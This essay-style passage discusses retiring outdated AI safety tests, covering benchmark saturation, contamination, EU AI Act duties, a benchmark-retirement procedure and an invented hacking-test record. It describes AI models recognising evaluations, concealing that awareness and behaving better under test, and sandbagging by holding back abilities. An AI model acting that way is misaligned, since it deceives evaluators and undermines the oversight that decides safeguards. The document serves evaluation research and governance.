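Physicists can fix Newton's formula with small corrections, but no small correction to the old result works in a singular limit. Evaluators can correct for awareness while it is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of runs when it believes the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises the test in a share w of runs, evaluators see misbehaviour in m(1 − w) of runs. With m at 10% and w at 20%, they see 8%, and can recover the true 10% by dividing by 1 − w, which is 0.8.

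As w approaches 1, the correction grows without limit. When the model recognises 98% of tests, evaluators have to multiply the misbehaviour rate they observe by 50. In 500 runs they would see misbehaviour once on average, and more than a third of the time they would see none. If the model always recognises the test, they see no misbehaviour, whatever the true rate is, and no correction can recover that rate. This does resemble a singular limit, but evaluators who track w can anticipate the problem.

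But they do need to know w. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%, so the gap was widening. If evaluators saw misbehaviour in 2% of runs, the formula would give a true rate of about 2.05% with w at 2.3%, and 10% with w at 80%. A model that can identify a test may not have this in mind on every run, so the true rate could be anywhere in between.

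The formula also assumes that awareness always improves behaviour, but Hsu and Arnesen's results went in the opposite direction. Even a correction in the right direction would be crude. If evaluators added 24 points, roughly the middle of the range, to every model's score, they would still be off by more than 13 points for the models at either end. Corrections also may not carry over to the next model. In the experiment with the added line, the effect was 4 points for Fable 5.1 and 27 for Fable 5.2.

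Capability tests have an advantage over alignment tests because a model can't solve a hard hacking task merely by recognising that it is a test, although it may find a way to cheat. The main danger is sandbagging, where a model holds back an ability it has. Evaluators have some ways to counter this, such as training the model further on similar tasks to bring the ability out.

### Looking for a counterpart to speed

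Physicists can measure a body's speed without using Newton's momentum formula, then use relativity to calculate the formula's error at that speed. To do the same for an AI safety test, evaluators would need a quantity they can measure without the test, and they would need to know how the test's error depends on it.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, meets the first condition. Developers know it before they run any test. Biderman and colleagues note that compute and model size together predict with reasonable accuracy a model's final training loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Researchers have recently extended such predictions to some benchmarks.

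The second condition is the problem. According to Biderman and colleagues, a smooth fall in training loss can hide sudden gains in particular skills. Near the point where an ability first appears, random variation alone can make similarly trained models turn out differently. Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level each year, a limit set at 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 10²⁴ within two years. Developers can use compute to decide when to recheck a test, but not to conclude that an unexamined model is within the test's limits.

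A linked scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index comes closer, because it estimates ability itself. A developer could use other tests to place a new model on the scale, and state that the hacking test is reliable up to a certain point on it. This would work fairly well for saturation, but badly for a model that is unusually strong at hacking. It could also fail for a model that recognises when it is being tested, because the scores used to place it on the scale may be wrong for the same reason.

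Model size is a poor predictor of awareness. Longterm Wiki reports that awareness rose smoothly with size across 15 openly available models, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. But OpenAI found that awareness on alignment tests rose tenfold within a single model, o3, during training.

For awareness, a more direct quantity to measure is the gap between behaviour under test and in real use. Hsu and Arnesen measured it for one kind of decision, and OpenAI has started to track it. This was possible because OpenAI has many records of coding agents that encountered warnings in real work. Evaluators have no such records for an attack on a power grid, and they can't reasonably wait for real attacks to produce them.

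METR warns that its time horizons are unreliable above 16 hours. This is the closest tests come to the known limits of a scientific theory, because the limit is set in human working time, which doesn't depend on the models. But it only marks the point where METR has too few long tasks. A model with a four-hour horizon could still have seen the tasks in training or recognised them as a test, so evaluators need a separate check for each way a test can fail.

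### Whether to keep a failing test

Scientists may keep a theory that fails some tests until they have a better one. There are good reasons to give developers the same freedom with safety tests. A flawed test may still catch a dangerous model, and repeating it on each new model can reveal a sudden change from one model to the next. If developers had to drop every test with a known fault, they might have none left, and some would release their models anyway.

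The argument against this freedom is that mistakes about tests can do more harm than mistakes about theories. An astronomer who trusts Newton's prediction for Mercury points a telescope slightly in the wrong direction, but a developer who trusts a false low score may release a dangerous model without the safeguards, monitoring and access limits it needs. Other people will suffer most of the resulting harm.

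False alarms also do harm. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests than with Fable 5.1 and said the safeguards were as robust as before. If so, roughly half of the earlier blocks protected nobody, and some of them presumably stopped legitimate research.

A test can be worse than no test, as in this invented example. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous and safeguards always work. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 100 units, and putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one causes a loss of 1. The developer can use a weak test that catches 60% of dangerous models or a strong one that catches 95%. Both wrongly flag 10% of harmless models.

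| Policy | Average cost per model |
|---|---|
| Release every model without safeguards | 5 |
| Add safeguards only if the weak test raises an alarm | 2.1 |
| Add safeguards to every model | 0.95 |
| Add safeguards only if the strong test raises an alarm | 0.35 |

Trusting the weak test leads to more than twice the losses of having no test and protecting every model. A test would have to catch at least 83% of dangerous models to do better than that policy. But trusting the weak test is much better than releasing every model without safeguards, so whether a failing test does more harm than good depends on what the developer would do without it. If a rule requires safeguards until a test rules out danger, the weak test should no longer be used to clear models. If developers would release models without safeguards when they have no test, withdrawing the weak test could make things worse unless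 the rule changes at the same time.

The consequences also affect how a developer should treat a result close to a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of the pace of its AI research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company estimated the pace at 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 recalculations reached 2 or more. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. The blogger is right to object that these figures can't rule out a doubling, because the interval extends above 2. The day after the release, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models.

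Developers can therefore keep a test that no longer tracks capability reliably, much as scientists can keep a flawed theory, but with less freedom in how they use it. They can use the test for research, to compare models and to raise alarms, as long as nobody uses a low score to declare a model safe outside the range where the test is valid.

### What remains of the three demands

A developer should still state the old test's limits, but as limits on what can be inferred from its results. They have to cover the model's ability, what it saw in training, how hard evaluators worked to elicit its best performance, and how often it recognised the test. No formula extends these limits to untested models, so they can cover only conditions that someone has checked. Kuhn objected to such narrow limits because scientists who stay within them never discover anything new. That matters much less for a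 safety test, because the usual result of excessive caution is some unnecessary safeguards.

Developers should still check that the new test reproduces the old test's results on weaker models, where those results were sound. But two tests may agree perfectly on models that don't recognise that they are being tested, and both may fail on a model that does. So developers also have to examine the new test on the newest model, for instance by changing what they tell the model about the test's purpose and seeing whether the score changes.

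Evaluators should still explain why the old test failed, but this requirement is weaker than it is for scientific theories. Physicists derived the error in Newton's theory from relativity, and evaluators have no comparable theory of AI. They can still find a cause by experiment, as Hsu and Arnesen did when they changed the stated purpose and the results shifted. That is enough to check whether the new test has the same fault.

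## Rules and proposals for retiring a test

A developer who knows the limits of an old test still needs a procedure for withdrawing it. Someone has to determine that the test no longer supports a claim, warn the people who rely on it and decide what to do about models already cleared using it. San Joaquin and colleagues presented such a procedure at a workshop on AI governance in July 2025. Their procedure has no legal force, and European law covers only parts of the problem.

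### Seven grounds for retirement

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven grounds for retiring a benchmark. Four are described above: saturation, contamination, a high rate of errors in the answer key, and assumptions that no longer hold.

- Statistical bias. If nearly all the samples in a test for detecting faults are normal, a model can score well by calling everything normal.
- Task obsolescence. The task no longer matters, or models have effectively solved it. One large collection of tasks, for example, gives unscrambling letters the same weight as reasoning about causes.
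- Semantic drift. The meaning of words or labels changes while the questions stay the same.

The list has no numerical thresholds. San Joaquin and colleagues compare it to case law, in which people use past decisions to decide new cases. This makes the list easy to extend, but a developer and a critic could both cite it and still disagree about whether errors in 5% of the questions are too many.

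The reason for retiring a test also suggests how much of it to retire. If questions have leaked or the samples are unbalanced, the benchmark's makers can often remove the leaked questions or rebalance the samples and keep the rest. A test usually needs to be retired entirely if its tasks are obsolete or its assumptions no longer hold. If its answer key has errors, the decision depends on how many there are and whether anyone can correct them.

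### Assessment, report and notification

The procedure has three steps:

1. In the assessment, reviewers check the benchmark against the seven grounds at regular intervals. They look at how scores have changed, read published criticism and ask the people who use the benchmark.
2. The retirement report gives the reasons, the version affected, a timetable, any alternatives and instructions for reading past results. It also names a contact and says who may still use the benchmark, for instance for research.
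3. Notices go out through the channels where the benchmark first appeared, and directly to important users.

Notices matter because people keep using datasets after their makers withdraw them. Ananny, Corry and colleagues found several cases of this in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*. San Joaquin and colleagues, who built on that work, also want every benchmark to carry a version number so that readers can tell which version a score comes from.

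Government agencies, industry panels and public-interest groups could also start the procedure and publish lists of retired benchmarks. In one invented scenario, a university group has run out of money to maintain a test of whether models can help make controlled chemicals. A safety institute asks the group to retire the test, waits a set period for an answer and then retires it itself. In another, the institute acts first because the matter is urgent. The group appeals and adds new chemical compounds to the test, and the institute directs readers to the improved version. Every appeal would have a named contact and a timetable, and the group could propose partial instead of full retirement.

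San Joaquin and colleagues also wrote two sample reports, in which the tests' faults are real but the decisions and dates are fictional. One announces in May 2025 that the original SWE-bench will be retired that November, and recommends SWE-bench Verified instead. Anyone who switched in November would have done so about three months before OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. A retirement report therefore also needs a review date for the replacement test.

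The other sample report, on a smaller version called SWE-bench Lite, advises readers to recalculate old results without the faulty tasks, which is possible only if someone kept the result for each task. If five of the 50 tasks in the invented hacking test turned out to be impossible, the first model's score would rise from 6% to 6.7% (30 successes in 450 attempts), and its developer could still clear the model.

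The procedure needs changes before anyone applies it to dangerous-capability tests. Under the list, a task that models have "effectively solved" is obsolete, but if the task is breaking into a computer network, the developer should treat the solution as a warning before calling the test out of date. None of the seven grounds for retirement mentions models that recognise a test, although the ground of lapsed assumptions could cover them. The retirement report names an alternative if one exists, but the procedure has no rule for developers to follow if none does.

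San Joaquin and colleagues also suggest discouraging the use of retired benchmarks as a condition of compliance, even by barring models tested on them from the market. That could punish a developer who runs an old test alongside a new one for comparison. A better rule would forbid developers from claiming what the old test no longer supports.

### What European law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones) to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. The Act doesn't define when an old test stops meeting that standard.

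The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has more detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Developers who sign it take on several duties that affect ageing tests:

- Before release, they must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their argument that a model's risk is acceptable would no longer hold.
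- They must update their report on the model if one of those conditions occurs, or if something materially undermines the external validity of their tests, meaning how well the results stand for behaviour outside the test. A major improvement in testing methods can also require an update.
- For their most capable models, they must send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.
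- They must keep records of their tests, including the results, for at least ten years after release.

The second duty comes close to a rule for retiring a rule-out inference, because a developer whose test has failed must reconsider every claim that depended on it. San Joaquin and colleagues wrote that no regulator required anyone to reassess whether benchmarks were still valid. That is no longer quite true for companies that sign the code, which the Commission had published nine days before their talk. But the code only requires updates within "a reasonable amount of time", and it doesn't require signatories to warn other developers who use the same test.

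The code also allows signatories to use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, although they should generally use state-of-the-art methods. A developer could therefore use an old hacking test on a small model, provided the test is still valid for such models.

### A shortcut that depends on old tests

A signatory can skip some of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores at most negligibly higher than the older one on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks. For example, a small model that scores below a cleared one on every hacking and biology benchmark might not need outside testers.

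Saturation could make that condition ineffective. If a cleared model and a much stronger one both score 98%, the stronger one appears no more capable. The European Commission guards against this by also requiring that the developer know of no difference in capability that would materially increase the risk. Developers must also allow a safety margin for measurement error. People could disagree about whether a saturated benchmark still counts as state of the art, so developers would do well to exclude such benchmarks from the comparison.

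If the older model loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the full assessment. That is a long time compared with the pace of progress, since the time horizon of the best models would double twice in six months at the rate METR measured for 2024 and 2025. Several models may have relied on the same reference, so retiring one test can affect models that never took it.

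### The Act's own ageing threshold

The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, an indicator that can go out of date. The provision reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend this threshold and add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the text as of 27 July 2026.

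It isn't obvious whether the Commission should raise or lower the AI Act's training compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold should continue to single out the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise it as more developers pass 10²⁵. But *Recital 111* mentions improvements in algorithms, and the threshold may need to fall as these let developers build equally capable models with less computing. The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold, so the rules can still cover a dangerous model when the number is outdated.

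Changing the threshold would change which developers must assess their models, but it would not retire any test they use or withdraw any conclusion they have already drawn.

San Joaquin and colleagues propose that the AI Office publish lists of retired benchmarks, and they cite Article 15(2) as its mandate to manage evaluations of high-risk models. But Article 15(2) only tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and Recital 74 uses the same verb. The article also concerns the accuracy and robustness of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the Act treats these systems separately from general-purpose models. The AI Office could still publish a list as guidance and consult it when judging whether a company's tests are state of the art, but Article 15(2) doesn't give it the power to ban a test.

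### Companies' own policies

Developers also write rules for themselves. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared three companies, noted that the companies may update their policies as they refine their evaluation methods. Permission to change a policy is useful, but it doesn't specify what result should lead to a change or who has to agree.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework pairs automated tests that the company can run often with slower "deep dives", such as work by outside experts. A deep dive can show that an automated test is producing a wrong result. OpenAI's own staff and leaders then decide what to do.

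Anthropic decided for itself when to stop relying on its automated AI research tests and what evidence to use instead, and OpenAI did the same when it dropped SWE-bench Verified.

### Retiring encryption methods in stages

Other fields have more experience retiring outdated standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) decides which encryption methods federal agencies may use, and it usually withdraws an old one over several years. In 2019, it classed encryption with Triple DES, a method from the 1990s, as "deprecated", which meant agencies could keep using it until the end of 2023 if they accepted the risk. After that, they could no longer encrypt new data with it but could still decrypt old files, which NIST calls "legacy use".

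AI evaluators could use similar categories, which are more precise than calling a test simply valid or retired. For example, a developer might stop using an old hacking test to clear new models but keep it to interpret earlier results.

NIST could withdraw its old encryption standard slowly because it had approved a successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, in 2001. Developers of AI tests rarely have that much overlap between an old test and its replacement. Carrying old results forward is also risky. An agency that can still decrypt an old file can't be sure the file has stayed secret, since an attacker may have copied it and broken the encryption later. Similarly, a model that an old test cleared may become dangerous when users find better tools for it, so its clearance needs review even if the test was sound at the time.

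### Making crash tests harder

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation funded by insurers, introduced a side-impact crash test in 2003. Few cars did well at first, but eventually almost all new cars earned the top rating. In 2021 the institute began using a heavier barrier that strikes the car at 37 miles per hour instead of 31, which increases the energy of the crash by about 82%. Only one of the first 20 small sport utility vehicles earned the top rating in the new test.

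The institute publishes the results under separate headings for the original and updated tests, so buyers don't mistake an old top rating for a new one. People were still dying in side crashes, often in more violent collisions than the old test simulated, which was also a better reason to change the test than the number of cars that passed. The institute could check the original test against those deaths too, and found that when another vehicle hit a car from the left, the driver was much less likely to die if the car had a good rating than if it had a poor one.

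A harder AI test needs a similar connection to the harm. But evaluators have no equivalent of accident statistics, because there have been too few serious AI-assisted attacks to show which test scores predict them.

### Obsolete psychological tests

The ethics code of the American Psychological Association separately bars psychologists from basing decisions on results that are outdated for the current purpose and on tests that are obsolete and not useful for that purpose. The code has no list of banned tests and no expiry dates, so each psychologist has to judge whether a result or test is still usable.

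Average performance on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, so test makers periodically reset the average to 100. A person who scores 74 on a test whose average was set 20 years ago might score only 68 on a current one. If a service is limited to people who score below 70, the choice of test determines whether that person qualifies. But a psychologist who wants to know whether a patient has declined since a head injury may still need the old score for comparison.

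An AI developer should distinguish between an outdated result and an outdated test. A model's result can go out of date while the test remains sound, for instance if the developer gives the model new tools after release. The developer then needs to repeat the test, because replacing it would waste work and prevent comparison with earlier models.

The psychologists' rule relies on individual judgement, which is its weakness. Psychologists answer to professional bodies that can discipline them, and they usually have little to gain from a particular patient's score. A company that has spent heavily on training a model has a much stronger interest in the model's score.

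### Who should decide

A developer can benefit from retiring a test or from keeping one. If its new model has just crossed a test's danger threshold, it can declare the test outdated and look for another on which the model scores low. If a flawed test makes its models look incapable, it can keep using that test.

San Joaquin and colleagues note that companies have little commercial reason to retire a benchmark on which their own models lead, and that the people who made a benchmark may resist retiring it to protect their work and reputation. A high hacking score can help sell a security product, but it also means the model needs stronger safeguards, so outsiders can't predict from a high or low score alone whether a developer will want to retire the test.

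Choosing a replacement test after seeing the results is especially risky. Suppose a developer tries a dangerous model on five possible replacements, each with a 20% chance of missing the danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one test clears the model is 67%. Reporting only that test would mislead readers, even if every test was run properly. Real tests share some weaknesses, so the true figure would probably be lower, but the developer should still choose the replacement before running the new model on it.

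Outside experts are an obvious alternative. The code requires signatories to use independent external evaluators unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The European Commission defines independent evaluators as people with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations. External evaluators still depend on the developer for early access, and they may also have their own test to sell.

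A government body has more authority, but it may be slow, short of specialists or under political pressure. The people who built the test know its faults best. None of these groups should make every decision alone.

One solution is to set different rules for using a test to clear a model and using it to raise an alarm. A developer should be able to stop using a test for clearance at once and without permission, because this usually leads to some extra safeguards. The developer should need independent approval to ignore an alarm or to start clearing models with a replacement test. An outside evaluator with evidence that a test is faulty should also be able to suspend its use for clearance.

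Competitors might abuse that power to delay each other. A short deadline for reviewing the evidence would limit the damage, and so would a rule that a suspension requires safeguards but does not automatically block a release. A false complaint would still harm the developer, but that harm is easier to repair than the harm from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards.

### Reasons to keep running an old test

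Researchers can keep a test after retiring a claim based on it. A long series of scores from the same test shows how fast models are improving and helps researchers link the test to a successor.

Old tests also remain useful for weaker models, including many with openly available weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw every copy, so evaluators should test it both in its original form and after extra training on hacking. If it still scores far below the level considered dangerous, an old test may provide good evidence at little cost.

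A saturated test can reveal that a safeguard has disappeared. In the earlier example, a developer trained a model to forget the material in a biology quiz, and its score fell from 80% to 30%. If the score rises to 75% after a later update, the update has probably undone the forgetting. The developer could also send the same set of dangerous requests to each version, even when nobody doubts what the models know. A drop in refusals from 95% to 60% between versions would mean that a safeguard has weakened.

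The longer a test stays in use, the more likely its questions are to leak and the more opportunity developers have to train for it. Familiar scores are also tempting to quote. A developer can reduce that temptation by printing the permitted use beside every score, as the crash testers do with their separate headings.

### An illustrative retirement record

The invented hacking test, which has 50 tasks and a danger line at 20%, shows what a complete record could look like. The developer cleared Model A, which scored 6%, and Model B, which scored 14%. Three stronger models have since scored 40%, 60% and 85%.

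| Entry | Decision |
|---|---|
| Claim supported | A model that scores below 20% can't give a technically minded non-expert serious help with an attack on a company network |
| Validity limits | Models no more capable than Model B on other tests, without special training in hacking, after thorough elicitation and with no sign that they recognise the test |
| Trigger | Three new models in a row reach 20%; or a leak, a faulty task or a change in the test's stated purpose could change a verdict; or 12 months pass without a review |
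| Extent | Partial: the test no longer clears models outside the limits, but a high score still raises an alarm |
| Overlap check | Eight older models and 20 security apprentices take the old test and its successor |
| Default without a successor | Every model outside the limits gets full safeguards |
| Reading of old scores | Model A stays cleared; the developer reassesses Model B and any model it cleared by comparison with B |
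| Decider | A panel of three people with no financial ties to the developer; the developer may suspend clearance by itself |
| Appeal | Anyone affected may appeal within 20 working days; the retirement stays in force meanwhile |

The first trigger refers to the danger line because the saturation index measures only how close together the top scores are. The number three is arbitrary, but the developer has to choose it in advance. Once harmless strong models reach 20% as often as dangerous ones do, a score below the line no longer helps to tell the two groups apart.

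A faulty task counts as a trigger only if it could change a verdict. Two broken tasks could lower a score by up to four percentage points, which would turn a true 22% into 18% and put it below the 20% danger line. They could not change the verdict on Model A, whose 6% would rise to at most 10%.

The panel reopens Model B's case because the decision to clear it ignored chance variation. If Model B's successes all came from the same seven tasks, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 27%, which includes the danger line. Model A's interval ends at about 17%. The developer has to add safeguards until it has better evidence, but it doesn't have to withdraw Model B immediately.

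For the overlap check, before anyone sees the new results, the panel decides which old verdicts were sound. If the successor test clears a model that set off an alarm on the old test, the panel investigates. The old alarm may have been false, or the new tasks may be harder than a real attack. Eight models are too few to settle which explanation is right, and nobody knows for certain which of them are dangerous.

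The apprentices provide a second check. The experts set the line at the point where a model gives a non-expert the skill of a trained apprentice, so real apprentices should reach the corresponding line on the successor. If all 20 do, the 95% confidence interval for the true share starts at about 83%, which just meets the standard from the earlier cost example. If any apprentice fails, the panel has to test more people or lower the line. The comparison assumes that the same tasks are hard for models and people, which may be wrong, so the panel also examines how the models fail.

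Suppose the developer then tests two new models while the successor is still unfinished. A small one scores 4% and meets all the limits, so the developer can clear it with the old test. A large one scores only 12%, although it beats the model that scored 85% on every other kind of task. The old rule would have allowed the developer to release the large model without safeguards, but under the record the developer adds them and checks whether sandbagging, weak elicitation or a broken scoring program lowered the score.
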